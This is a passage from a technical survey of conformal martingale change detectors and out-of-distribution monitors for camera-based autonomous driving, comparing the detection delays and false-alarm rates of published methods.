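The restarts invalidate Ville's guarantee, because the gambler now gets new money after every loss. A weaker guarantee takes its place. Vovk, Petej and colleagues (2021), in *Retrain or not retrain*, use CUSUM and the Shiryaev–Roberts test on conformal bets, and in both cases the mean time to false alarm is at least c frames for a threshold of c. The proof is short for Shiryaev–Roberts, which puts one new unit of money into the game at every frame:

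Rₙ = g(pₙ)(Rₙ₋₁ + 1).

Because the bets are fair, the Shiryaev–Roberts statistic R grows by exactly 1 per frame on average while nothing has changed, so it takes at least c frames on average to reach the alarm threshold c. CUSUM with the same threshold never raises an alarm earlier than Shiryaev–Roberts, so the same bound applies to it.

A threshold of 1,000 now guarantees a mean time to false alarm of only 50 s. Guaranteeing ten hours requires ln c = 13.5, as in the CUSUM examples. With ε = 0.5, the delay is then 9 frames for p-values of 0.01 and 30 frames for p-values of 0.1. If the shift raises a normally distributed score by one standard deviation, the bet gains 0.42 a frame on average, compared with 0.5 for the true likelihood ratio. The average delay is therefore about 32 frames instead of 27, a small increase for a test that doesn't need the densities. This result assumes a large supply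 of normal examples and a score that the shift raises.

The guarantee is also conservative. Normal data produce evenly spread p-values whatever the camera sees, so an engineer can estimate the real false-alarm rate by running the test on evenly spread random numbers. Vovk, Nouretdinov and Gammerman (2024), in *Validity and efficiency of the conformal CUSUM procedure*, suggest such simulations for choosing the threshold. For CUSUM with ε = 0.5 and c = 1,000, a standard approximation gives a mean time to false alarm of about 13,000 frames, or 11 minutes, while the guarantee is 50 s. For a mean time of ten hours, a threshold of 10.9 would be enough instead of 13.5, which shortens the delay for p-values of 0.1 from 30 frames to 24.

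In experiments, the delay depends heavily on the score and the bet. Volkhonskiy and colleagues generated normally distributed numbers whose mean rose by one standard deviation after about 100 frames, and gave every test the same 5% chance of a false alarm before the onset. CUSUM with the true densities took 6 frames on average to detect the change. The best conformal tests took 14 or 15 frames with a score that relied on the data being normal, and about 34 with a general-purpose score, the distance to the nearest training examples. A badly chosen bet raised the delay with the first score to 133 frames. At 20 frames a second, the difference between 6 and 34 frames is 1.4 s, most of the 1.9 s margin in the braking example, although Volkhonskiy and colleagues call their results comparable to those of the optimal tests.

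In 2021, Vovk and colleagues experimented with chemical measurements of wines. After training on white wines, they ran the test on 1,000 more whites and then 1,000 reds. The table gives the median number of reds before the alarm for three of the scores.

| Anomaly score | No restarts, threshold 100 | CUSUM, threshold 10,000 | Shiryaev–Roberts, threshold 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to the nearest training wine | 29 | 29 | 27 |
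| Signed error of a neural network's quality rating | 55 | 55 | 51 |
| Absolute error of a support vector machine's rating | 720 | 721 | 562 |

The choice of score changed the delay about 25-fold, while the choice of test hardly changed it. The test without restarts did well partly because of its low threshold and partly because its betting rule never staked all its money. The rule's logarithmic loss can't exceed about 0.007 per example on average, compared with 0.19 for the power martingale. A thousand clean examples also amount to only 50 s of driving, and a longer run would have favoured the restarts more.

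### The 2026 optimality results

For two decades, most of this work proved that conformal tests give few false alarms but measured their detection delay only in simulations. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026), in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales*, proved how long the delays of existing tests can be and designed tests with the shortest possible delay.

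False alarms can be controlled in two ways. One is to limit the probability of ever giving a false alarm to at most α, as Ville's inequality does. The other is to require a mean time to false alarm of at least γ, as in Lorden's theory. No test can have both a false-alarm probability below 1 and a finite mean time to false alarm, because any chance that the alarm never sounds on normal data makes the mean time infinite.

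With the first kind of control, a martingale without restarts can have a delay proportional to the length of the clean run. In one of Bhattacharyya and Ramdas's examples, the delay is at least about 9% of that length. With the second kind, they found cases where even the conformal CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts tests have delays that grow like √γ instead of ln(γ). For one false alarm every ten hours, √γ is about 850, more than 60 times ln(γ).

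This happens because these tests restart the total capital but not its division among the bets. Suppose a gambler divides the money equally between ε = 0.5 and the more cautious ε = 0.9. After 1,000 clean frames, the first bet has lost far more than the second, so nearly all the remaining money is in ε = 0.9. If p-values then fall to 0.01, a CUSUM on the total needs about 20 frames to reach 1,000, because very little money is in ε = 0.5, the bet that grows faster at such p-values. With the original equal split, it would need five frames.

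Bhattacharyya and Ramdas therefore start a new gambler, with the original split, at every frame. They multiply each gambler's capital by a weight and raise an alarm when either the sum or the maximum of the results reaches a threshold. If every weight is 1, a threshold of γ guarantees a mean time to false alarm of at least γ, and a chance of at most m/γ of a false alarm within the first m frames. The second guarantee is close to the criterion that Lai had proposed. If the weights add up to at most 1, a threshold of 1/α keeps the probability of ever giving a false alarm below α.

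As false alarms become rare, the delay with equal weights approaches ln(γ)/D, the same formula as for known densities. With weights that add up to 1, it approaches ln(T)/D, where T is the number of frames before the shift. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas prove that, to a first approximation, no test can do better when the shift comes late enough.

The stricter guarantee lengthens the delay. For a shift of one standard deviation after an hour of driving, with the probability of ever giving a false alarm limited to 0.1%, the leading formula gives a delay of 22 frames. The threshold and the small weight of a gambler who starts so late bring the total to about 46 frames, or 2.3 s. A test that allows one false alarm in ten hours needs about 27 frames. In the braking example, where the monitor has 38 frames, only this second test would usually be in time.

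To reach the optimum without knowing the shift, the test has to learn what shifted data look like. It divides the stream into short blocks, counts which ranks were common in the last block, and uses those counts to rank the next frames. The optimality theorem also requires a score that loses no information about the input. This is demanding for images, because a reconstruction error reduces thousands of pixels to one number. Any loss of information reduces D and lengthens the delay.

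Bhattacharyya and Ramdas simulated a simpler version with a fixed score and a single bet, ε = 0.15. The mean of normally distributed data rose by 1.2 standard deviations, and the false-alarm probability was limited to 5%. When the shift came after 2,000 clean frames, the restarted test detected it in all 50 runs, with a median delay of 34.5 frames. The test without restarts usually raised no alarm within the next 10,000 frames. This aggressive bet makes the comparison especially unfavorable to the test without restarts, because the logarithm of its capital falls by about 1.05 per clean frame. The restarted test did poorly when the shift came early, and it detected only 28% of shifts when only 250 clean frames preceded the shift.

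Computing time may be a problem too. As written, the full algorithm updates every bet of every past gambler, which takes 2.6 billion multiplications per frame after an hour at 20 frames a second. Grouping the sum by bet instead of by gambler would reduce this to about 72,000, which a car's computer could manage.

A result by Bhattacharyya and Ramdas helps explain the poor results for early shifts. They prove that if the shift comes at a fixed frame T, any test that limits the probability of a false alarm to α for all possible data will detect some shifts with a probability hardly above α, however long it waits. Suppose a monitor with no other data sees three clear frames and then endless fog. The stream differs from normal driving in fog only in those three frames, and waiting adds no more clear frames.

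The p-values have the same limit, because each shifted frame joins the set with which later frames are compared. If 100 normal frames precede the shift and every shifted frame scores higher than all of them, p-values start near 0.01. By the hundredth shifted frame, they can lie anywhere between 0 and 0.5. The new distribution gradually becomes the new normal and the capital stops growing, which Vovk and colleagues call decay. Running the test on a large set of normal examples before the drive postpones the problem, as with the 1,000 extra white wines.

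### Exchangeability, and why video lacks it

All these guarantees assume that normal data are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the same examples is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, and so are the cards of a shuffled deck. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas's delay results assume independence, which is a stronger condition.

Vovk showed how much the order of data matters by running a conformal martingale through 9,298 images of handwritten digits from a standard collection. With the images in their original order, the martingale's capital rose to 4.7 × 10¹⁸, overwhelming evidence that the order was not random. After he shuffled them, the capital ended at 0.014.

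Consecutive video frames are not exchangeable, because shuffling them produces a visibly different film. An unusual lorry that stays in view for a quarter of a second may give five frames in a row with p-values of 0.01. With ε = 0.5, these frames take the capital from 1 to 3,125, which sets off an alarm at 1,000. Under exchangeability, Ville's inequality limits the chance of ever reaching that threshold to 0.1%, but five views of one lorry are hardly more evidence than one. The restarted tests and the optimal tests of 2026 have the same weakness.

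Allowing for the correlation between frames makes the test slower, as it does with CUSUM. If the engineer keeps only one frame a second, a test that needs 16 frames takes 16 s. The simulated-driving detectors of the early 2020s use martingales on video despite the correlation, so their false-alarm rates have to be measured in experiments.

### Telling new data from old

Luo, Sinha and colleagues (2022), in *Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction*, avoid the correlation by treating a whole episode, such as one taxiing run of an aircraft, as a single observation. They also replace the anomaly score with a neural network trained to predict which of two images is newer. The network receives the images in random order, one from an earlier episode held out of its training and one from the newest episode. If nothing has changed, no network can do better than chance.

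Each correct guess multiplies the capital by 1.46 and each wrong one by 0.54, which is a fair bet at even odds. The alarm sounds when the capital reaches 100, so the chance of ever giving a false alarm is at most 1%. Reaching 100 takes at least 13 episodes, even if every guess is correct. After each episode, the new image is added to the training data and the network trains a little more, which took less than two seconds on a laptop.

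The main experiment used the flight simulator X-Plane 11, in which an aircraft used a camera to steer along a runway. Luo and colleagues trained the network on morning and afternoon runs, then presented evening runs in order as the light faded. They compared the network with the conformal test from the wine experiment, once on raw images and once on features from a ready-made neural network. They averaged the results over 100 trials.

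| Method | Episodes until alarm | Missed shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Recency prediction | 14.5 | 0% |
| Conformal test on image features | 37.4 | 1% |
| Conformal test on raw images | 161.2 | 34% |

The reported speed-up of up to 11 times is relative to the test on raw images. The speed-up over the test on features is 2.6 times, which means that much of the improvement comes simply from processing the images with a network. The average of 14.5 is close to the minimum of 13, which means that the network was almost always correct, starting with the first evening runs. A less cautious bet could have been even faster.

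In 300 trials without a shift, recency prediction gave two false alarms (0.7%), which is within the guaranteed limit of 1%. When the camera was slightly askew, it raised the alarm after an average of 21.8 episodes and detected the shift in all 100 trials.

Luo and colleagues also tested their method on a real robot that floats on a granite table and steers by camera towards a docking target. After each episode they stuck another white strip over the target. Their method raised an alarm at episode 21, nine episodes before the robot first failed to reach the target, which was enough time for an operator to clean or replace it. Neither conformal test raised an alarm before the failure.

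This kind of warning suits gradual shifts caused by wear, dirt or changing seasons. Luo and colleagues say they did not design the method to trigger a safety response within an episode, and a warning that takes 13 more runs is too slow for an aircraft that suddenly meets fog on the runway. A fleet can shorten the delay because each vehicle supplies its own episodes. Fifteen aircraft taxiing at the same time could together provide enough evidence in a single run, if the shift affects all of them and none fails before the run ends.

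## Detectors that judge windows of camera frames in simulated driving, 2020 to 2024

A car that drives into heavy rain needs a warning during the same drive, preferably within a second. In 2020, Cai and Koutsoukos applied conformal p-values and test martingales to camera images arriving 20 times a second. Other researchers built on their design over the next four years, often using the same driving simulator, CARLA.

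### Two anomaly scores

The score has to be ready before the next frame arrives, which rules out using the distance to the nearest training examples. In *Real-time out-of-distribution detection in cyber-physical systems with learning-enabled components*, Cai and Koutsoukos (2022) searched 8,160 training images for the ten nearest to a new frame, and the search took about 2 s. Their own detectors use neural networks that learn the normal images in advance, so they don't have to search the training set while the car is moving.

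One of the networks is a variational autoencoder, which compresses an image into a probability distribution over lists of numbers, with a mean and a spread for each number, rather than into a single list as an ordinary autoencoder does. The detector draws N lists from this distribution and decodes each into a slightly different reconstruction of the frame. The score of each reconstruction is its squared difference from the real frame.

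The other network uses deep support vector data description (SVDD). It learns to map normal images close to one fixed point, and it scores each new frame by its squared distance from that point. The network has no bias terms (constants that a layer adds to its output), because with them it could map every image to the fixed point and learn nothing. The SVDD network is trained only to recognise what is normal, whereas the autoencoder is trained to reconstruct images and detects shifts as a by-product.

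### From scores to an alarm

Both detectors turn each score into a p-value by comparing it with the scores of 2,040 held-out images, then combine N p-values in the simple mixture martingale, M. N is the number of reconstructions of a single frame in the autoencoder detector and the number of frames in a sliding window in the SVDD detector. Because the sliding window drops older frames, a long stretch of in-distribution driving does not keep lowering M.

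The SVDD detector raises the alarm when ln M exceeds a threshold τ. The autoencoder detector has no window, so it adds up the evidence from successive frames with a CUSUM:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + ln Mₜ₋₁ − δ),

with an alarm when S exceeds τ. Subtracting δ keeps ordinary fluctuations from adding up.

In 2020 Cai and Koutsoukos argued that the N reconstructions give independent p-values. They corrected this in 2022, explaining that the reconstructions all depend on the same frame, so their p-values are neither independent nor uniformly distributed. Twenty reconstructions of one odd frame therefore provide less evidence than twenty frames would. The 2022 paper also reports that the values of M for normal and rainy frames overlapped by about 32%. A threshold on M alone would have given many false alarms, and the CUSUM removed nearly all of them.

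A smaller problem is that the p-value formula leaves out the usual +1, so a frame that looks odder than all 2,040 held-out images gets a p-value of zero, and M becomes infinite. Any implementation needs a minimum p-value, such as 1/2,040.

### The emergency-braking test

In the main experiment, a car approaches a stopped car at 90 to 100 km/h from about 100 m away. One network uses camera images to estimate the distance to the stopped car, with an average error of 0.56 m in normal conditions. A second network controls the brakes to stop the moving car 1 to 3 m short of the stopped one. The simulated rain changes only the images, not the grip of the tyres.

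Cai and Koutsoukos simulated 200 runs. The rain stayed within the range of the training data in 108 of them and gradually rose above that range in the other 92. In one of those 92, the rain exceeded the range after 2 s, the error in the estimated distance grew to almost 11 m, and the car hit the obstacle.

Neither detector missed any of the 92 shifts. For the autoencoder, the thresholds below are given as δ and τ.

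| Detector | N | Threshold | False alarms in 108 normal runs | Average delay in frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 5 | 5, 42 | 2 | 17.91 |
| Autoencoder | 5 | 5, 49 | 0 | 19.84 |
| Autoencoder | 10 | 6, 156 | 0 | 18.65 |
| Autoencoder | 10 | 10, 106 | 0 | 19.30 |
| Autoencoder | 20 | 16, 250 | 2 | 17.63 |
| Autoencoder | 20 | 18, 240 | 0 | 18.46 |
| SVDD | 5 | 8 | 2 | 15.12 |
| SVDD | 5 | 9 | 1 | 20.85 |
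| SVDD | 10 | 12 | 1 | 14.38 |
| SVDD | 10 | 14 | 0 | 17.78 |
| SVDD | 20 | 16 | 1 | 12.02 |
| SVDD | 20 | 17 | 0 | 13.29 |

The detectors are probably somewhat worse than these numbers suggest. Cai and Koutsoukos searched for thresholds that kept the average delay below 25 frames, so it is unsurprising that every delay in the table is below 25 frames. They describe no separate set of runs for the search. If they tuned the thresholds on the same 200 runs, the detectors would probably do worse on new ones.

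The normal runs add up to less than 13 minutes of driving. As with the hundred runs in the earlier example, seeing no false alarms in such a short time doesn't rule out a rate of one every four minutes or so.

The SVDD detector with N = 20 and a threshold of 16 gave one false alarm in the roughly 15,000 windows of the normal runs, most likely because neighbouring frames are correlated. If the frames were exchangeable, each window would exceed this threshold with a probability of at most e⁻¹⁶, or about one in nine million, and the chance of any false alarm in these runs would be below 0.2%.

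### Whether the car could still stop

The average delays of 12 to 21 frames correspond to 0.6 to 1.04 s. At the initial speed of 26.9 m/s, a car would cover 16 to 28 m in that time. The simulated car covered less because it was already slowing down, but it was also closer to the obstacle by the time the rain became heavy. In one normal run, it covered 95.6 m in 7.0 s, an average of about half its initial speed, which suggests steady braking at about 3.8 m/s² from the start.

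Suppose the wrong distance estimate makes the controller release the brakes as soon as the shift begins. If the shift begins after 2 s of steady braking, the car is travelling at 19 m/s and is 50 m from the obstacle. Full braking at 8 m/s² must then begin within 1.4 s, or 28 frames, which is longer than every average delay in the table. If the shift begins after 4 s, the car is travelling at 11.5 m/s with 19 m left, and the limit falls to 19 frames. Three of the twelve settings are then too slow on average, and computing time uses up the remaining margin for several others.

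This assumption is pessimistic because a misled controller may still brake a little. Cai and Koutsoukos stopped each simulation when the alarm sounded, so their experiment can't show whether the assumption holds. They don't report how many collisions the alarms would have prevented. For their other experiment, with misleading lines painted on the road, they report neither delays nor a count of false alarms.

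### The length of the window

A long window smooths out single odd frames, but it also dilutes the first shifted ones. Just after a sudden shift, a 20-frame window holds one shifted frame and 19 normal ones.

The next table shows calculations for two extreme cases for three of the SVDD settings, using natural logarithms and a lowest p-value of 1/2,040. In the sudden shift, every new frame has this p-value. In the mild shift, all frames in the window have the same moderately low p-value, and the table gives the highest p-value that still raises the alarm.

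| Window | Threshold | Sudden shift: frames until the alarm | Mild shift: highest p-value that raises the alarm | Measured delay in gradual rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 frames | 9 | 3 | 0.010 | 20.85 |
| 10 frames | 14 | 5 | 0.020 | 17.78 |
| 20 frames | 17 | 7 | 0.047 | 13.29 |

In the experiment, the longest window detected the shift sooner than the shortest because the rain thickened slowly. The evidence was weak at first, and a 20-frame window can raise an alarm on p-values that would not trigger a 5-frame window. After a sudden shift, such as mud on the lens, the shortest window would be four frames faster than the longest, so the experiment doesn't show that 20 frames is the best length for detecting sudden failures.

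The SVDD detector with a 10-frame window needs five frames of extreme evidence but took almost 18 frames on average, so most of the delay was due to the slow start of the rain.

In 2022 Cai and Koutsoukos chose the window length by measuring the correlation between the scores of different frames. The average correlation fell below 0.1 for frames more than nine apart, so they used windows of at least ten frames. This is a sensible way to avoid very short windows, but it doesn't make the frames inside a window independent, because each frame still resembles its neighbours even when those at opposite ends are nearly unrelated.

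A window's length in seconds depends on the camera's frame rate. The 2022 paper includes a test on real recordings from Ford cars, taken at 7 frames a second. The networks were trained on a drive along freeways in cloudy weather, and the shifted data came from residential streets in sunshine. In 50 normal and 50 shifted stretches of 20 s each, the detectors gave no false alarms, and the average delays were 10 to 14 frames. These delays were shorter in frames than in most of the simulated runs but longer in seconds, at 1.4 to 1.9 s, during which a car at 50 km/h covers 20 to 27 m.

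### Ignoring pixels that don't matter

A monitor that compares whole images can react to things that don't affect the driving, such as the badly reconstructed speed-limit sign in the braking test. In several follow-up studies, researchers tried to make the score depend on what the learned component uses.

*Detection of Dataset Shifts in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Cai, Ozdagli and Koutsoukos, 2021) uses one network both to estimate the distance and to reconstruct the image. Layer-wise relevance propagation traces the distance estimate back through the network to find the pixels that contributed most to it. The detector gives the reconstruction errors at those pixels more weight.

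Cai and colleagues tested it on heavy rain, a lead car of twice the normal size, and distances between 15 and 45 m, which they had left out of the training data. With and without the weighting, the detector caught the rain and the oversized car in all 50 runs of each. For the left-out distances, it missed 11 to 14 of 50 runs without the weighting, depending on N, and 2 or 3 with it. But the weighting also raised false alarms from none to 3 or 4 in 50 normal runs. One probable cause is that the lead car fills more of the image as it gets closer, so more pixels count as relevant and the p-values fall even in normal conditions.

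The rain in this test was heavy throughout each shifted run, so there was no onset within the run, and the paper gives no delays. Cai and colleagues also acknowledge that using the distance estimate did not significantly improve on methods that use only the image.

The 2022 study did measure the delay. It used saliency maps, which also mark the pixels that most influence the output, and repeated the braking test with the same thresholds.

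| Detector | N | Delay, unweighted | Delay, with saliency map | False alarms, unweighted | False alarms, with saliency map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 10 | 18.65 | 23.36 | 0 | 0 |
| Autoencoder | 20 | 18.46 | 22.83 | 0 | 0 |
| SVDD | 10 | 17.78 | 18.10 | 0 | 1 |
| SVDD | 20 | 13.29 | 14.32 | 0 | 0 |

Across all settings, the saliency maps added about four frames to the autoencoder detector's delay and one frame to the SVDD detector's. False alarms hardly changed.

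Cai and Koutsoukos see the later alarms as an advantage. In their view, an alarm when the rain is only slightly above the training limit is too early to be useful, because the distance estimate is still accurate. They may be right, but they measured the delay only from when the rain passed the limit. Testing their claim would require measuring it from when the distance error becomes large.

### Finding the cause of the shift

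An alarm is more useful if it indicates the cause, because rain and glare may call for different responses. *Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Latent Space of β-VAE* (Ramakrishna, Rahiminasab and colleagues, 2021) uses the compressed numbers inside a variational autoencoder instead of the reconstructed image. Setting a factor β above 1 during training pushes the network harder to keep these numbers simple, so some of them each come to respond mainly to one feature, such as rain or brightness.

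The detector uses the five most informative of 30 compressed numbers. Its score is the average Kullback-Leibler divergence between their distributions and a standard normal distribution. Two of the five also serve as indicators, one for rain and the other for brightness. When the simulated car entered an unfamiliar road in familiar weather, the detector raised the alarm while both indicators stayed low, so neither rain nor brightness caused the alarm.

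The delay averaged 12.6 frames over four kinds of sudden shift, compared with 11 for an SVDD detector and 13 for one based on reconstruction. At 13 frames a second, 12.6 frames is almost 1 s. The car in this experiment moved at 0.5 m/s, so it covered half a metre in that time. At the speed in the braking example, it would have covered 26 m.

Most of this delay comes from the alarm rule. Ramakrishna and colleagues compute ln M over a 20-frame window, then apply a CUSUM that adds ln M minus 14 to a running sum at each frame and raises the alarm at 100. Even if every shifted frame had a p-value of 1/2,000, about the lowest possible with their held-out set, ln M would exceed 14 only at the sixth frame and the sum would pass 100 only at the twelfth. A better score could therefore hardly have shortened the measured delay. The 20-frame window alone, with the threshold of 17 in the earlier table,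 would need only seven such frames but would give less protection against false alarms.

The fallback in these runs was to hand the steering to CARLA's autopilot. It reads the road layout directly from the simulator and doesn't need a camera, so a real car has no equivalent.

Ramakrishna and colleagues also tried the detector on a short sequence from nuImages, a collection of real street images taken twice a second. It missed the first five of 70 shifted images, a delay of 2.5 s.

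### Motion and the order of frames

Other detectors detect anomalies that appear only across several frames. Feng, Ng and Easwaran (2021), in *Improving Variational Autoencoder based Out-of-Distribution Detection for Embedded Real-time Applications*, based their score on optical flow, the apparent movement of the image from one frame to the next. Falling snow, for example, moves differently from the road and buildings. Their detector passes horizontal and vertical movements to separate encoders and measures how far the encoders' outputs depart from their normal distribution.

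The version that Yuhas, Ng and Easwaran tested in *Design Methodology for Deep Out-of-Distribution Detectors in Real-Time Cyber-Physical Systems* (2022) takes six successive flow images as each input, computed from seven camera frames. At 20 frames a second, these frames span 0.3 s, so a sudden change in the scene takes that long to fill the whole input. This window is part of the network's input, and the p-values or the alarm rule may add another.

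*CODiT* (2022) also scores a whole window at once. Its network learns how its output should change when the timing of a window changes, for instance when the order of the frames is reversed. On unfamiliar video, the output deviates from this pattern, and the size of the deviation is the anomaly score. The detector repeats this n times with different alterations to get n p-values for the same window.

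It combines the p-values by Fisher's method, which compares −2(ln p₁ + … + ln pₙ) with a chi-squared distribution with 2n degrees of freedom. Five p-values of 0.1, each unremarkable alone, combine to 0.011. This is correct if they are independent. If all five repeat the same information, the combined p-value should still be 0.1, about nine times what Fisher's method gives. Some dependence seems likely because all n p-values describe the same frames. Accuracy improves with n, but computing time grows in proportion to it.

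### Comparing frames with stored examples

In *Memory-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Learning Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Statistical Guarantees*, Yang, Kaur and colleagues (2024) built a detector that stores a small set of training images as "memories" instead of using an autoencoder, which they consider hard to train well. A clustering algorithm picks the memories so that every training image is close to at least one. The detector compares each new frame with the memories using a standard measure of image similarity based on brightness, contrast and structure in small patches.

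This makes the alarms easier to explain. In one example, an emergency-braking network trained only on cars misjudges a bicycle, and the car crashes into it. The detector flags the image and marks the pixels that show the cyclist. The same approach works for lidar, which measures distances with laser light.

Yang and colleagues judge a window by the harmonic mean of its n p-values, n/(1/p₁ + … + 1/pₙ). They chose it because its false-alarm guarantee, unlike that of Fisher's method, doesn't require independent p-values, which makes it better suited to video. Five p-values of 0.1 have a harmonic mean of 0.1, so repeated information counts only once.

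The disadvantage of the harmonic mean is that it does not accumulate weak evidence across frames. A hundred frames with p-values of 0.1 have a harmonic mean of 0.1, whereas a martingale would have raised the alarm long before. The harmonic mean depends mostly on the lowest p-value, and a longer window dilutes that value's effect. One frame at 0.001 among others at 0.5 gives 0.005 in a window of five frames and 0.019 in a window of 20.

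The guarantee also applies to each window, not to a whole drive. If 5% of normal windows raise an alarm and the detector judges one separate window per second, the driver gets a false alarm every 20 s on average.

### Computing time as part of the delay

More computation can improve a detector's score, but the car keeps moving while the detector computes. In the 2020 braking test, the autoencoder detector took about 19, 37 and 75 ms per frame with 5, 10 and 20 reconstructions. Going from 10 to 20 reconstructions shortened the best delay without false alarms by about 10 ms, from 18.65 to 18.46 frames, but added about 38 ms of computing time per frame.

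The actual delay from computing would be much longer, because frames arrive every 50 ms. A detector that needs 75 ms per frame and processes every frame falls another 25 ms behind each time. In a run where the rain passes the limit at frame 40, the alarm would be due at about frame 58, when the detector would be almost 1.5 s behind. It could skip every other frame, but then it would gather evidence at half the rate. The SVDD detector avoids this problem because its computing time is negligible for any window length.

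The successors also had little time to spare. The 2021 regression detector with relevance weighting and N = 20 usually took about 48 ms, but its slowest frame took 55 ms. The β-VAE detector took 74 ms on a single processor core, and a new frame arrived every 77 ms. Using all 30 compressed numbers instead of five would have taken about 400 ms. Newer hardware would shorten all these times, but a detector in a car has to share that hardware with the driving software.

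Yuhas and colleagues developed a systematic way to speed up such detectors. They note that a car at 100 km/h travels 28 m during a 1 s detection but only 2.8 m during a 100 ms one. A genetic algorithm tests combinations of image size, colour or greyscale, and shrinking method, and keeps those that detect shifts best. They then store the network's numbers with fewer bits and measure the response time on the small computers of toy-sized robot cars.

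Accuracy here is measured by AUROC, the probability that a random shifted input scores higher than a random normal one. The β-VAE detector's response time fell by 37.5% and its AUROC by 3.5%, while the optical-flow detector's response time fell by 51.2% and its AUROC by 0.7%. Some changes reduced accuracy on particular shifts by more than an average would show. With colour images of 26 by 26 pixels, the β-VAE detector still recognised unusual brightness (AUROC 0.823) but did no better than chance on rain (0.5).

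Even a 3.5% loss in AUROC can lengthen the detection delay considerably. If scores are normally distributed, the original detector's AUROC of 0.831 corresponds to a shift of 1.36 standard deviations, and 0.802 corresponds to 1.20. If each frame gave an independent score, a CUSUM that allows one false alarm in ten hours would need about 15 frames to detect the first shift and 19 to detect the second. The extra four frames take 0.2 s at 20 frames a second. A 37.5% cut in response time would make up for that only if the original detector took more than half a second per frame or was too slow to keep up with the camera. The optical-flow detector's smaller loss would add less than one frame, so its trade of accuracy for speed looks much better.

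Yuhas and Easwaran modelled an emergency-braking system in which an obstacle-recognition network and an out-of-distribution detector compete for a shared processor, and either can trigger the brakes. They defined risk as the probability of each kind of failure times its severity, which they set at 3 for failing to brake and 1 for braking needlessly. An optimiser then chose the image sizes and thresholds of both networks together, for a small embedded computer and images with simulated rain.

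| System | Images per second | Lowest risk |
|---|---|---|
| Obstacle network alone | 4 | 0.6337 |
| With detector | 3 | 0.2735 |
| With detector | 4 | 0.2104 |
| With detector | 5 | no workable design |

Yuhas and Easwaran report a 42.3% reduction in risk, from 0.6337 to 0.2104. That figure is in percentage points, and the relative reduction is 67%. The best design shrank the obstacle network's images from 192 to 160 pixels square to make room for the detector. It used a β-VAE detector because the reconstruction-based one missed too many deadlines.

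Most of the remaining risk came from needless braking. Needless braking has a severity of 1, so the system must have braked without an obstacle in more than 10% of frames, or at least once every 2.4 s on average. Braking that often would be intolerable in normal traffic, but 80% of the images in the data set showed more rain than the training images, and the model counts a correct detection of rain on an empty road as needless braking.

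The model judges each frame separately, so it doesn't include the delay a window would add. At four frames a second, the 1.9 s margin of the braking example contains only seven frames. A CUSUM that needs 27 frames to detect a shift of one standard deviation would take almost 7 s.

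## 2020 to 2026: measuring how early an alarm precedes failure

A delay of 20 frames may be harmless on an empty road but fatal when the car ahead has stopped. Some researchers have therefore measured how long before a failure the alarm is raised, and given a detector credit only for alarms that leave enough time to react.

### SelfOracle

Stocco and Calzana's detector, SelfOracle, uses only the camera images and does not use the internals of the network that steers the car. At each frame, it takes the unweighted average of an autoencoder's last k reconstruction errors and raises the alarm when that average exceeds a threshold fitted to normal driving.

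They tested it in the Udacity simulator, where a network trained on human driving steers a car around a closed track. Three such networks each drove three tracks in sunshine and in seven other conditions: nightfall, rain, snow, fog, and nightfall combined with each kind of weather. The light and weather changed gradually in cycles of 60 s. In all, the cars hit something or left the road 765 times.

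Stocco and Calzana then split the recordings into windows of 30 frames, or about 3 s. The window that should contain an alarm ends just before the 50 frames reserved for the response, so an alarm after that counts as a miss. An alarm well before the window counts as false, even in thick fog. They ignored the 60 frames after each failure, while the car was getting back on the road. The table shows the results for their best-known version, which uses a variational autoencoder.

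| Intended false-alarm rate | Failures predicted | False alarms in altered conditions | False alarms in normal conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 405 of 526 (77%) | 11.9% of windows | 4.6% of windows |
| 1% | 294 of 526 (56%) | 5.2% of windows | 0.2% of windows |

The paper's introduction reports the 77% alongside a false-alarm rate of 1% in normal driving, but the results table gives 4.6% for that setting. With non-overlapping 3 s windows, 4.6% means about one false alarm a minute. The stricter threshold gives about one every 25 minutes and misses almost half of the failures.

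In altered conditions, seven in ten alarms at the looser threshold were false by this definition. Many of them probably detected a real shift but wrongly predicted a crash.

Stocco and Calzana also report warnings up to 6 s before failure, because the detector's performance fell only slightly when they required that much lead time. They advise caution about this result. The weather in their runs was abnormal long before most failures, so an early alarm may indicate thick fog rather than an approaching crash.

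### Attention maps and disagreeing networks

A monitor that examines only images is unlikely to detect a badly trained steering network on a sunny day. *ThirdEye* (Stocco, Nunes and colleagues, 2022) instead uses the network itself to compute an attention map, a type of saliency map for the steering angle. It adds random noise to several copies of the image, calculates the derivative of the steering angle with respect to every pixel in each copy, and averages the results.

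In their example, the map concentrates on the lane edges during normal driving. A few seconds before the car left the road, much of the attention had moved to the background. ThirdEye reduces each map to one number, such as its average brightness or its average change since the last frame, and sets the threshold as SelfOracle does. Stocco and colleagues report that ThirdEye predicted up to 98% of more than 350 failures, up to 3 s ahead.

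In *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*, Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024) used a more direct sign of trouble, the variance in steering angle across many copies of the steering network. They trained each copy from a different random starting point. The copies tend to output similar angles for familiar images and different angles for unfamiliar ones, so the variance can serve as the anomaly score. For example, if five copies output 1, 2, 2, 2 and 3 degrees, the variance is 0.4. If they output −5, 0, 2, 5 and 8 degrees in snow, the average is still 2 degrees, but the variance is 19.6.

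Monte Carlo dropout is a variant that needs only one trained network. It runs the network many times on the same image, randomly switching off different parts each time, and measures how much the outputs vary.

Grewal and colleagues compared these scores with SelfOracle and ThirdEye on 265 failures in the Udacity simulator. The failures happened in extreme weather and darkness, in milder rain, fog and snow, or in sunshine with steering networks that had training faults. They also corrected the timing used in earlier tests, which had applied a fixed window of 15 frames to recordings from machines with different frame rates, making the warning times in seconds inexact.

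The next table shows the share of failures for which each detector raised an alarm in the one-second window 1, 2 or 3 s before the failure. Precision is the share of alarms that were correct.

| Detector | 1 s before | 2 s before | 3 s before | Precision at 3 s | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SelfOracle | 94% | 79% | 64% | 53% | 12.8 ms |
| ThirdEye | 93% | 89% | 82% | 24% | over 250 ms |
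| Dropout, 32 runs | 98% | 95% | 83% | 34% | 13.6 ms |
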